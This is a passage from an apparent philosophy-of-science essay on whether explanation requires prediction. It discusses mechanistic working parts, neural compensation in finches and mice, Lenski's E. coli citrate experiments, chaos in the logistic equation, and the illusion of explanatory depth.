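2. Touching the plant changes the folding, so it must change at least one of those activities, such as the release of potassium.
3. If the touch affected the potassium through the folding, or the folding through the potassium, one of them would be a cause of the other. Most mechanists deny this, because the release of potassium is part of the folding, and nothing causes a part of itself.
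4. The touch must therefore affect the folding and the potassium by separate routes, so it is not an intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes the leaves fold, and to any other mechanism. If the top-down clause is necessary for being a working part, no mechanism has working parts. If it is only part of a sufficient condition, nothing meets that condition.

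Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses its target, as a person with thick fingers presses two keys at once. Watering a plant with a high-pressure hose is fat-handed if the jet also damages the plant, but a gardener can avoid the damage by using a watering can. No touch, however gentle, can make a mimosa's leaves fold without changing any of the activities that make up the folding, because the folding consists of those activities.

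Baumgartner and Gebharter thought the objection does not apply to the bottom-up clause, since a part can change without the whole changing. Felipe Romero, who made a similar argument in 2015, thought interventions are fat-handed in both directions. Bert Leuridan had suggested avoiding the objection by accepting that wholes and their parts cause each other. But such causation would be very strange, because it would act instantaneously and in both directions between things that occupy the same place.

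### Changes that cannot be separated

Baumgartner and Gebharter turned the difficulty into a test. Suppose a touch, a shake and a hot match all make the mimosa fold its leaves, and all of them also change something in the cells. If each had two separate effects, we should eventually find something that folds the leaves without changing the cells. If we search for a long time and find nothing that does, the best explanation is that the changes in the cells are part of the folding itself.

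Baumgartner and Casini defend a definition based on this idea, which they call No De-Coupling. A part is a working part if it belongs to at least one set of parts that meets two conditions. Every cause of the phenomenon, including any that researchers discover later, must also change at least one member of the set, and removing any member from the set must make this false. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps as members of different sets. The bottom bracket doesn't, because the things that make a bicycle move don't also change the bracket.

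In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel raised several objections to earlier versions of this approach. One is that nobody can check every cause, so researchers could never settle whether something is a working part. This seems tolerable, since few scientific conclusions are beyond revision. Another is that the test doesn't clearly exclude a car's windscreen as a working part of its driving, because smashing the moving car with a huge hammer both stops it and breaks the windscreen. Requiring the set of parts to be minimal should exclude the windscreen, because the set would work just as well without it.

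A third objection is more relevant to prediction. The test treats a phenomenon as a single variable, but a nerve impulse rises, peaks and falls, and different channels are responsible for different stages. We could learn that sodium channels belong to the right set without knowing whether blocking them would prevent the rise or delay the fall.

### Parts as links between input and output

Craver and colleagues replied to the basic objection by arguing that experimenters never need to intervene on a whole. When experimenters put a rat in a pool, they intervene on the start of a process. The input, such as being put in the water, affects a working part, which in turn affects the output, such as reaching the platform. Their own example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The touch makes a sensory neuron fire, and the signal passes through other neurons to the muscles.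 Nothing in this chain has to cause a whole that it is part of.

They replaced mutual manipulability with four conditions, which together are enough to establish that something is a working part:

- If experimenters provide the input while blocking the part, the output changes or fails to occur.
- If they stimulate the part, the output occurs.
- If they provide the input and the output occurs, the part is active too.
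- The activity that they block or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity that they record, and in an overlapping range.

The last condition, called matching, excludes some false links. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the sensory neuron fire faster, and firing fast enough can kill the neuron, but brushing never makes it fire that fast. Matching also helps with the swimming rat's heart, since swimming speeds the heart up, while stopping the heart keeps the rat from the platform. The virtual corridor experiment comes close to satisfying the condition, because Robinson and colleagues stimulated the same cells they had recorded.

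Baumgartner and Casini object that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that one causal path leads from the input to the part and another from the part to the output. Recording plus either blocking or stimulating would then be enough, and matching would have no purpose. Or it might mean that influence sometimes passes all the way from the input through the part to the output. If so, the four conditions are not enough, and Baumgartner and Casini describe an imaginary system to prove it.

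In this system, the input always switches on a second part, which we call the detour. The rest of the system's behaviour depends on background conditions, which have three possible states.

| Background | When the tested part is on | When the output occurs | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always, unless blocked | When the part and the detour are both on | Blocking |
| B | Only when stimulated | When the part is on | Stimulating |
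| C | When the input is on | When the detour is on | Recording |

If researchers happen to do each experiment in the background where it succeeds, all four conditions hold. Matching holds too, because the part can only be on or off. Yet the input never affects the output through the part, because the input switches the part on only in background C, where the part has no effect on the output.

The example is artificial, but real experiments can have the same problem. The three experiments on the hippocampus used drugged rats in a pool, mice in a virtual corridor and rats in a cross-shaped maze, and the hippocampus may not do the same thing in all of them. As a better test, Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background constant, preventing the detour from responding to the input, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

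They also deny that the bottom bracket is causally between pedalling and moving, because pedalling has no effect on it. If the bracket counts as a working part simply because the process depends on it, then so do gravity and the oxygen in the air. Craver's original requirement that X be part of S would exclude both, since neither is part of a bicycle, but Craver and colleagues had dropped that requirement as unnecessary.

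Krickel had already proposed an account that keeps this requirement. It divides the phenomenon into stages. Something that happens inside an animal is constitutively relevant to what the animal is doing if an earlier stage of the behaviour causes it and it causes a later stage. Suppose a mouse enters the pool, turns left, and reaches the platform. If the left turn affects what the hippocampus does next, and this affects when the mouse reaches the platform, the hippocampus is a working part. The turn and the later hippocampal activity don't overlap, so one can cause the other even though both are parts of the same swim. The mouse's stomach is normally irrelevant, since it and the swim don't affect each other. It would be relevant if moving fast made it growl and the growling disturbed the mouse's movements.

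Krickel's definition concerns particular occasions, so it excludes the imaginary system, which has no background in which the input affects the part and the part also affects the output. But experimenters can't repeat an occasion with only one thing changed. They have to compare similar trials, as Krickel acknowledged, and must then make sure that the background is the same.

### What knowing the links makes predictable

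If working parts are causal links between an input and an output, explaining a whole by its parts may not differ from ordinary causal explanation. Weinberger argued that nobody had shown that it does. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z. We can call the whole chain C, which makes Y a part of C, but adding the name explains nothing. Baumgartner and Casini regard the lack of a clear difference as a serious defect in the account of parts as links, because Craver originally aimed to describe a kind of explanation distinct from causal explanation. Weinberger was content to do without one, because finding the links still helps us predict whether the input will produce the output when circumstances change.

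His example is a drug that lowers cholesterol but raises blood pressure, and works better in people with high blood pressure. Statisticians call blood pressure a mediator here because part of the drug's effect depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug lowers cholesterol by 30 points if blood pressure rises and by 10 points if it doesn't, and that high blood pressure alone doesn't affect cholesterol.

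People who take the drug also get the rise in blood pressure, so their cholesterol falls by 30 points, which is the total effect. If a second drug kept their blood pressure at its original level, their cholesterol would fall by only 10 points, which is the direct effect. If their blood pressure rose by the same amount without the drug, their cholesterol wouldn't change, so the indirect effect is 0. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to 30 because the other 20 points require both the drug and the rise in blood pressure. A trial that measured only the total effect wouldn't show that the second drug would remove two-thirds of the benefit.

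Rats can find the platform in several ways, one of which depends on the hippocampus. Rats with hippocampal damage can still swim to a platform they can see. Someone who knows this can predict that lowering the platform out of sight will hinder these rats much more than healthy ones.

### When brains compensate

These predictions assume that the rest of the system stays as it was. Baumgartner and Gebharter made this explicit by stipulating that experimenters have cancelled out any compensation for the change, and noted that mutual manipulability requires this. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip couldn't compensate for a broken transistor, but brains often compensate for damage, sometimes in less than a second.

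In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues compared two ways of disabling Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain. Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which controls the bird's song. Silencing Nif briefly with a drug badly disrupted the song, but when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the song recovered within days. In rats that had learned a skilled sequence of movements, briefly silencing the motor cortex likewise disrupted the sequence, but the rats recovered it after permanent damage to the same area.

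Taken alone, the silencing experiment would suggest that a finch needs Nif to sing, and the permanent damage would suggest that it doesn't. Recordings from HVC helped to explain the difference. Losing the signals from Nif disrupted HVC's activity at first, but it returned to normal over the same few days as the song. Otchy and colleagues concluded that the immediate effects of silencing a region may reflect disruption elsewhere rather than what the region itself does.

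In 2016 Nuo Li, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues reported much faster compensation in mice. The mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited, and licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to lick. The researchers used light to silence this area on one side of the brain early in the wait. When they stopped, the activity quickly returned to what it would have been, and the mouse could still lick the correct way. When they silenced both sides, the difference in firing between left and right licks did not return. Each side can apparently use the other to restore its activity, so silencing one side makes the area look much less important than it is.

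The hippocampus can seem unimportant to memory for a similar reason. Weeks after a rodent has learned to fear the place where it received a shock, damaging the hippocampus or silencing it with a drug often leaves the memory intact. In 2011, Inbal Goshen, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues used light to silence hippocampal neurons only while mice were being tested, and the mice no longer showed fear. When the researchers extended the silencing to last about as long as a drug's effect, the mice remembered again, probably because other regions had taken over.

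### Are the parts separately changeable?

Disabling one part of a brain seems to change the rules that other parts follow. This compensation appears to show that brains lack the modularity Woodward required, but the finches and the mice differ.

The mouse results do not clearly violate the requirement. Suppose each side of the premotor cortex maintains its own plan and copies the other side's plan if it loses its own. Silencing one side doesn't change the rule the other follows, so we can use the two rules to predict both results. A silenced side can recover its plan from the other side, unless both were silenced and there is no plan left to copy. A prediction that silencing one side would ruin the plan fails because it leaves out part of the system.

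In the finches, HVC seems to change after the loss of Nif. At first, it may still respond by its old rule to signals that are now unusually weak. A few days later, it produces normal song with the same weak signals. Anyone who assumed that the rule had stayed the same would predict that the bird would never sing properly again. It may therefore be possible to change Nif and HVC separately over an hour but not over a week.

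We can make the model modular again by including the adjustment in it. Suppose HVC's activity equals its sensitivity multiplied by its input, normally 1 × 10 = 10. Losing Nif halves the input, so activity falls to 5. Now suppose HVC's sensitivity rises enough each day to make up half the remaining shortfall. Activity is then 7.5 after one day, 8.75 after two and about 9.4 after three. The rule for adjusting sensitivity is the same before and after the damage, and we can use it to predict both the spoiled song and the recovery.

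Woodward's requirement still holds, but partly because we can choose what the model includes and what period it covers. This makes the requirement harder to refute and less informative about brains. It still has some content, because researchers can test the added rule. For example, if sensitivity depends only on HVC's overall activity, a bird kept from practising should recover just as well.

### Defining a working part and finding one

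Craver and colleagues think that a part belongs to a mechanism because it contributes to a continuous process leading from the input to the output. They regard the effects of manipulating it as "evidence for, rather than constitutive of" that continuity. The finch case supports this view over any simple definition of a working part in terms of experimental results. Whether disabling Nif spoils the song depends on how long the researchers wait, but whether Nif was contributing to the song before they disabled it can't depend on that.

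A more careful definition can avoid this problem. Krickel defines working parts by their causal relations, and defines causation by what would happen under interventions that hold other relevant causes fixed. By that standard, a change in HVC's sensitivity after the loss of Nif doesn't count against Nif being a working part, just as the second kidney's extra work doesn't count against the first. Baumgartner and Casini don't use Woodward-style interventions to pick out working parts, but their definition still depends on which things would change together.

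This disagreement matters less for the question of prediction than it may seem. Baumgartner and Gebharter list it as uncontroversial that a working part must make a difference to the whole under some circumstances. The difficult cases meet this weak condition. Removing one kidney matters if the other is missing, removing the bottom bracket matters at once, and silencing Nif matters for a few days. So even if interventions don't define a working part, an account that correctly identifies the working parts implies that changing any of them would make a difference in some circumstances. This supports a weak version of the requirement on explanations, though philosophers who distrust claims about what would have happened could still reject it.

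Someone who can identify a system's parts may still be unable to predict much about them. Silencing Nif showed that a finch's song normally depends on it, but not whether Nif supplies the song's pattern or only keeps HVC working normally. These two possibilities lead to opposite predictions about a bird that has lived without Nif for a week.

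## Evolution and chaos

In the cases so far, predictions failed mostly because someone didn't know the parts of a system or had left one out. But the outcomes of evolution and chaotic systems can be impossible to forecast even though biologists know how natural selection works and a chaotic system may follow a single short equation. Since the 1950s, philosophers have used evolution to argue that people can explain what they could never have predicted.

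### Hempel's thesis and Scriven's reply

Their target was a consequence of Hempel's covering-law model, in which an explanation derives an event from laws and circumstances. A prediction can have the same form. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the only difference is what we know first. We explain an event when we know it has happened and then find the premises, and we predict it when we have the premises first. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon". Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

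Hempel and Oppenheim knew that many ordinary explanations fail this test. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this a fault in the explanation, which includes no laws and too few of the circumstances.

Michael Scriven, in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959), argued that the thesis was at fault. Which animals survive depends on their surroundings, and biologists can seldom predict how those will change. If a flood covers a dry region and only the animals that can swim survive, their swimming explains their survival, even if nobody could have foreseen the flood. Scriven concluded that the purpose of evolutionary biology lay "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction", a line Douglas quotes in *Reintroducing Prediction to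 Explanation*.

The flood is a weak counterexample. Hempel could include it among the circumstances, and anyone who knew about it in time could have predicted which animals would survive. Scriven granted that a biologist could have said beforehand that swimmers would probably survive if a flood came. He thought such conditional predictions had no value for forecasting unless somebody could foresee the flood or cause one. But they answer what-if questions, which is all that Woodward's theory of explanation requires.

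Scriven's other example is harder for Hempel. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. If a patient has paresis, his syphilis seems to explain it. But a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that he would not get paresis. Hempel answered that syphilis is not an adequate explanation of paresis, just as buying a lottery ticket doesn't explain winning the lottery.

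That is a fair answer if we ask why this patient developed paresis when most others with syphilis didn't. It is less convincing if we ask why he has paresis and his healthy neighbour doesn't. Without the infection, or with early treatment, he would not have developed it. A doctor who knows this can prevent paresis without being able to predict who would have developed it.

Douglas agrees that the symmetry thesis is too strict, because it requires an explanation to predict the very event it explains. She thinks a scientific explanation only has to help us make some new, testable predictions. Evolutionary theory does this well, contrary to what Scriven suggested. For example, we can use it to predict which fossils we will find in rocks of a certain age, and that we will find no human fossils beside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots gives us either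 no clear predictions or false ones.

This is a good reason to take evolutionary theory more seriously than Kipling's story, but it isn't quite the requirement in dispute. Digging up a fossil doesn't perturb the evolution of the animal that left it. A theory could correctly predict many features of undiscovered fossils without being able to predict what would have evolved under different conditions.

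### Evolution in twelve flasks

Scriven could not run evolution twice to see whether it would turn out the same way, but Richard Lenski found a way to do this with bacteria. In 1988 he started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain, and they have since passed 70,000 generations. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings, and then run out of glucose. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later.

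Much of the evolution was the same in all 12 flasks. Every population evolved to grow faster on glucose than its ancestor. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted a simple curve to this improvement over the first 20,000 generations and found that it predicted the next 30,000 well. All 12 populations also lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within about 2,000 generations.

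Lenski's group worked out why the bacteria so repeatably lost the ability to grow on ribose. Mutations that destroy this ability are unusually common, occurring about five times in every 100,000 cell divisions. A flask holds hundreds of millions of bacteria by the end of the day, so thousands of new mutants arise daily. These mutants also grow one or two per cent better on glucose than bacteria that can still use ribose. Their numbers and steady advantage made them almost certain to take over, although nobody could have predicted which cell's descendants would do so.

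The flasks have always contained plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species. None of the populations overcame it for more than 30,000 generations, but one had done so by generation 31,500.

The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask. Or it might have needed a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with the right earlier mutations. Reviving frozen samples and letting them evolve again could distinguish these explanations. Citrate users should appear equally often whatever the age of the sample if the first is right, but more often in later samples if the second is.

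Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski ran this test in three different ways and published the results in 2008.

| Replay | Number of cultures | Cultures that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successes came from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that an earlier mutation, which had arisen by generation 20,000, had made the change possible or at least much more likely. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* likewise took the replays as strong evidence against the explanation that a single rare mutation was responsible.

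*Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) treats the experiment as a test of Stephen Jay Gould's claim that life would turn out differently if we could replay its history. The experiment partly supports Gould, since even the late samples seldom produced citrate users again. But a biologist who accepts the second explanation can predict that replacing a late sample with an early one will lower a culture's chances of success, without knowing which culture will succeed.

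Comparing the 12 flasks shows how often an outcome occurs from the same starting point. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) calls this design a parallel replay, because identical populations evolve side by side. Only the replays from frozen samples show how changing the starting point changes the odds of that outcome.

### An equation that nobody can use to forecast for long

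Mutations happen by chance, so it might seem that chance is what prevents us from forecasting evolution. But some systems are equally hard to forecast even though they involve no chance at all. A well-known example is a simple model of an animal population that breeds once a year:

next year's x = r·x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its largest possible size, and r is the growth rate. A larger population has more young, but the factor 1 − x reduces their number as the population gets crowded.

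Suppose r is 4 and a biologist estimates x at 0.3, but the true value is 0.3001. We can calculate both the biologist's forecast and the actual outcome.

| Year | Forecast from 0.3 | Actual value from 0.3001 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.8621 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 | 0.0338 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |
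| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 | 0.4881 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 | 0.9536 |

By year 13 the forecast is useless, and a year later it is almost as wrong as it could be. To see why, we can write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. The next value is then

4 sin²θ(1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step therefore doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. The error in x doubles on average, though not exactly at every step, until it is too large to grow further. Doubling 0.0001 thirteen times gives about 0.8, which is most of the range of x.

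Measuring x a thousand times more accurately extends the biologist's forecast by only about ten years, because an error that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten. Even if the biologist measures x exactly, rounding errors make the forecast useless after about 50 years on a computer that stores numbers to 16 digits.

Now suppose somebody lowers r to 2.5, perhaps by reducing the food supply. Whatever the value of x at that moment, as long as it is above 0 and below 1, it will settle at 0.6. We can find this value by asking when x stops changing. That requires x = 2.5x(1 − x), so 1 − x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. To see that x actually goes there, suppose it is slightly off, at 0.6 + ε. The next value is

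2.5(0.6 + ε)(0.4 − ε) = 0.6 − 0.5ε − 2.5ε²

If ε is small, the last term hardly matters, so each step roughly halves the error and reverses its sign. Starting from 0.3, for example, x goes to 0.525, 0.623, 0.587 and 0.606, and then keeps getting closer to 0.6. The biologist who was wrong about year 14 can correctly predict that x will settle near 0.6, even without measuring it first.

A prediction can be about a particular outcome, such as the size of the population in year 14, or about how the pattern of outcomes responds to a change, such as lower growth turning an erratic population into a steady one. Someone who understands the equation can make the second kind of prediction even if they are very bad at the first.

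Even when r is 4, we can predict how often x will fall in a given range. In the long run, for almost every starting value, x spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. A farmer could therefore predict how often the population would collapse, but not in which years.

Patterns are not always easy to predict, though. At r = 3.82 the population varies erratically, but at r = 3.83 it settles into a three-year cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Somebody who knew r only to the nearest tenth could not tell which would happen. So even predicting how a change affects the overall pattern may require details that nobody can measure.

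The example also shows the difference between what a model implies and what a person can do with it. If the starting value is exactly 0.3001, the equation implies exactly one value for year 14 and one for year 1,000. It therefore determines what would have happened from any slightly different start, but nobody can work this out for a real population because nobody knows x exactly. The model would meet a requirement that explanations imply very detailed predictions, but if people had to be able to make those predictions in order to understand a system, nobody would understand chaos.

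### Mechanisms that work only once

Machamer and Bogen would object to this whole line of argument because they think a causal explanation describes what actually happened, which makes questions about what would have happened irrelevant. Machamer (2002) held in *Activities and Causation* that activities are enough to deal with the philosophical problems of causation. Bogen (2008) developed a similar view in *Causally productive activities*, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that "cause" gets its meaning from more specific words such as "scrape", "burn" and "push".

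Suppose a tent collapses in a wind. The wind may have caused the collapse, or the tent may have fallen for some other reason while the wind was blowing. On Bogen's reading of Anscombe, the only difference is that in the first case the wind blew the tent down. No general rule about winds and tents makes this true, nor does any fact about what the tent would have done in still air.

This view suits mechanisms that work irregularly. Bogen (2005), in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, argued that producing an effect differs from producing it regularly. Many synapses in the brain fail to release their chemical signal most of the time when an impulse arrives, but when one does release it, the impulse is still the cause. The minimal definition even allows a mechanism to work only once, as the one that led to citrate use nearly did.

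Bogen (2004), in *Analysing Causality*, also argued against counterfactuals themselves. Aristotle discussed the claim that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If the future is open, nothing today makes that claim true or false. Bogen thought the same goes for many claims about what would have happened. An example would be the claim that if somebody had warmed one of Lenski's flasks by a degree in 1990, its bacteria would have been using citrate by 2003. If mutation is a matter of chance, history could have gone either way from that point, and nothing that actually happened settles which, so the counterfactual has no truth value. But a claim about what caused a mutation that did occur can be true, so its truth can't depend on counterfactuals like this one.

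One reply is to ask about probabilities instead. Woodward (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Explanation*, argued that even in a world governed partly by chance, it can be definitely true that an outcome would have had a certain probability if something had been different. Physiologists may not be able to say whether a particular synapse would have released its signal with more calcium around it, but they can say that release would have been more likely.

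Bogen had considered this reply and doubted that the probabilities would always be well defined, since they depend on how we weigh the many ways history could have continued. The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested that a suitable measure over these possibilities might solve the problem, and Bogen admitted that he could not rule this out. The citrate replays make the doubt less worrying in at least some cases. They show that the chance of citrate use depended on which cells the researchers started with, although they don't show what would have happened in the original flask.

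Bogen also worried that in a world without chance, nothing could have happened except what did. Claims about what would have happened otherwise would then describe impossible situations, and so be either all true or all meaningless. Woodward replied that "impossible" here should mean contrary to the laws of nature, and a different starting point usually doesn't violate those laws. The population equation, for example, involves no chance, and if the biologist's population started at 0.3001, it could not have started at 0.3. But the equation still gives a definite number for what would have followed from 0.3.

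### Which activities mattered

The more serious objection to Bogen and Machamer is that we can't tell from a list of everything that happened which parts mattered. In an example of Salmon's, a man named John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills dissolve in his stomach, and their chemicals enter his blood and interact with molecules in his tissues, but none of this explains why he isn't pregnant.

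Woodward's explanation is that Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either, whereas his wife might have. Bogen thought we don't need to ask what would have happened without the pills once we know some ordinary facts about actual bodies. The pills prevent pregnancy by stopping the ovaries from releasing eggs, thickening the mucus that sperm must pass through, and so on. Jones has no ovaries, eggs or womb, so the chemicals can't have these effects in him.

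Bogen is right that we can settle the case by learning about anatomy. But it is hard to see why the missing womb matters unless it means that Jones could not have become pregnant, whether or not Jones took the pills. Bogen also granted that someone who knows these facts might be able to say what would happen under an intervention. This concession matters more to the question of prediction than the disagreement about what causation is. Even if an explanation isn't about what would have happened, anyone who can say which activities mattered can also answer some what-if questions.

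Longer chains of events cause more problems for the view. Suppose a dog bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger, so the next day he uses his left forefinger to press a button that sets off a bomb. Each event leads to the next, but most people would deny that the bite caused the explosion. Woodward used this case against Machamer's description of a mechanism as a series of stages, each of which produces the next. Usually we can infer that the first stage of such a series produces the last, but here we can't. We can see why by asking what would have happened without the bite. The man would have pressed the button with his right forefinger, and the bomb would have exploded anyway.

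In *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion* (2004), Stathis Psillos went further and argued that an account of mechanisms depends on counterfactuals, but counterfactuals need not depend on mechanisms. To say that two parts interact, rather than merely change at the same time, we have to say that one makes a difference to the other. On this view, words such as "push" and "bind" still involve counterfactuals, because "the wind pushed the tent over" partly means that the wind made a difference to the tent.

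A defender of activities can reply that some causes make no difference to whether their effects occur. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone smashes it, the first stone is the cause, even though the second would have smashed the bottle a moment later. This is a problem for a simple counterfactual view, but it doesn't show that what-if questions are irrelevant. Somebody who knows which stone hit the bottle can still predict that catching the first would delay the smash and that catching both would prevent it.

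Bogen and Woodward also disagreed about how to interpret experiments. One example was Karl Lashley's work on rats that had learned a maze. He blinded them, and after some retraining they ran it about as well as before. When he then damaged their visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see, they ran it less well. Lashley concluded that this area must do more than process vision. For Bogen, experiments like this compare actual results with other actual results. Woodward replied that the comparison supports Lashley's conclusion only if the surgery was an intervention, meaning that it did not affect the rats' running except by damaging the visual cortex.

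The two sides nearly agree, though, on the requirement on evidence. Much of the evidence in Bogen's own history of neuroscience comes from perturbation experiments. In the 1880s Walter Gaskell slowed animals' hearts by stimulating one set of nerve fibres and speeded them up by stimulating another. He also found that an exhausted heart needs rest before it can beat at full strength again, whereas a heart slowed by a nerve does not. He concluded that the nerve wasn't simply wearing the heart out.

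### Coarse predictions and fine ones

These cases refute the symmetry thesis, because we can explain why a patient has paresis or a population uses citrate even though we could not have predicted it. Explanation is still connected to prediction, since the same explanations support coarser predictions about what a change would do.

Biologists now know quite a lot about the mechanism of citrate use, for example. In 2012 Blount, Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues reported that *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off when oxygen was present. In the population that came to use citrate, a stretch of DNA had been duplicated, which put a copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. When the researchers gave many copies of this new arrangement to bacteria that couldn't use citrate, the bacteria gained the ability. Biologists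 who understand this mechanism can predict that removing the gene will take the ability away, though they couldn't have used it to forecast when or in which flask the duplication would happen.

Changing the conditions can also make a rare outcome common. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* under conditions that favoured citrate users much more strongly. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, each within 12 to 100 generations, and argued that citrate use took so long to evolve in Lenski's flasks because of the way he ran the experiment. The replays still show that earlier mutations made a difference under Lenski's conditions. But the 2016 result means that citrate use is unpredictable only under some conditions, and that an explanation of its rarity should mention them.

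Under a reasonable version of the requirement, an explanation therefore only has to imply that changing at least one of the things it mentions would have changed the outcome, its timing or its probability. Even the explanation that cites the burst tyre meets this requirement, since replacing the worn tyre before the journey would have made the accident less likely. The explanation that cites the man's pills doesn't meet it, and neither does one that just says an event was bound to happen.

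The requirement on people has to be even weaker, because some answers that follow from an explanation need calculations or measurements that nobody can make. We can reasonably expect someone who understands the population equation to know that x settles down when r falls to 2.5, but not to know without calculating that x has a three-year cycle when r is 3.83. We also shouldn't expect anyone to forecast x in year 14.

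We can't directly test even coarse predictions about events that nobody can repeat, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. Most palaeontologists think that an asteroid killed them, and that *Tyrannosaurus* would not have died out when it did if the asteroid had missed. We have good evidence for this from the rocks and from what we know about the effects of large impacts. We can explain why the dinosaurs died without knowing which animals would be alive today if it had missed. That is a much finer question, and if Bogen is right about chance, it may have no answer.

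## What people understand of everyday devices

The prediction requirement is easier to test on people's understanding of a lock or a zip than on their understanding of evolution, because experts know how these devices work and nearly everybody has used them. Psychologists have found that people often think they understand such devices until somebody asks them to explain one. Some philosophers think these findings support the view that understanding is an ability rather than a feeling, but they disagree about which ability.

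### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. The instructions, reproduced in the blog post *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*, told them to say how each step causes the next and to write "GAP" wherever they weren't sure.

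After giving their explanations, the participants rated again how much they had known at the start. They did so again after trying to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and once more after reading an expert's explanation. Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that the ratings dropped sharply and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People were much better at judging how well they knew facts (such as the names of capital cities), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and the plots of films, so general overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the illusion.

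Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand devices. When a device's parts are visible, people may mistake what they could work out by looking at it for what they already know. Knowing what a part does can also feel like knowing how it works, so someone who knows that brakes stop a car may assume they know how brake pads work. People also rarely have to explain how something like a zip works, so they have few chances to discover that they can't.

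In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) objected that the instructions for the first rating were ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a likely confusion. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People who give themselves a 6 for locks may similarly mean that they can lock a door. In that case they answered a different question rather than overrating their understanding.

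Later experiments have found the same drop in ratings but make it harder to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, including the five people hadn't explained. Second ratings are often lower than first ones even when nothing happens in between, so two further experiments included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues concluded that trying to explain one thing makes people report knowing less about others, even when the two are as unrelated as zips and snow.

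A person who fails to explain a zip therefore seems to lose confidence generally, not only because they have noticed a gap in what they know about zips. The drop in ratings is good evidence that the feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide to actual understanding, but we can't use it to measure what someone understands about a particular device.

### Drawing a bicycle

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested people's knowledge more directly by asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle. Some people joined the front wheel rigidly to the back one, which would make steering impossible. Many put the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

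| Group | People | Frame wrong | Pedals wrong | Chain wrong | At least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 12% | 7% | 36% | 44% |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 23% | 11% | 50% | 60% |
| Cycling experts, no hint | 68 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% |

People did almost as badly when they only had to pick the correct picture out of four, so poor drawing wasn't the main problem. In that task, 40 per cent of the first group, 55 per cent of the second and 13 per cent of the experts made at least one mistake. Lack of experience with bicycles wasn't the main problem either, since 97 per cent of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride and 45 per cent of them owned a bicycle.

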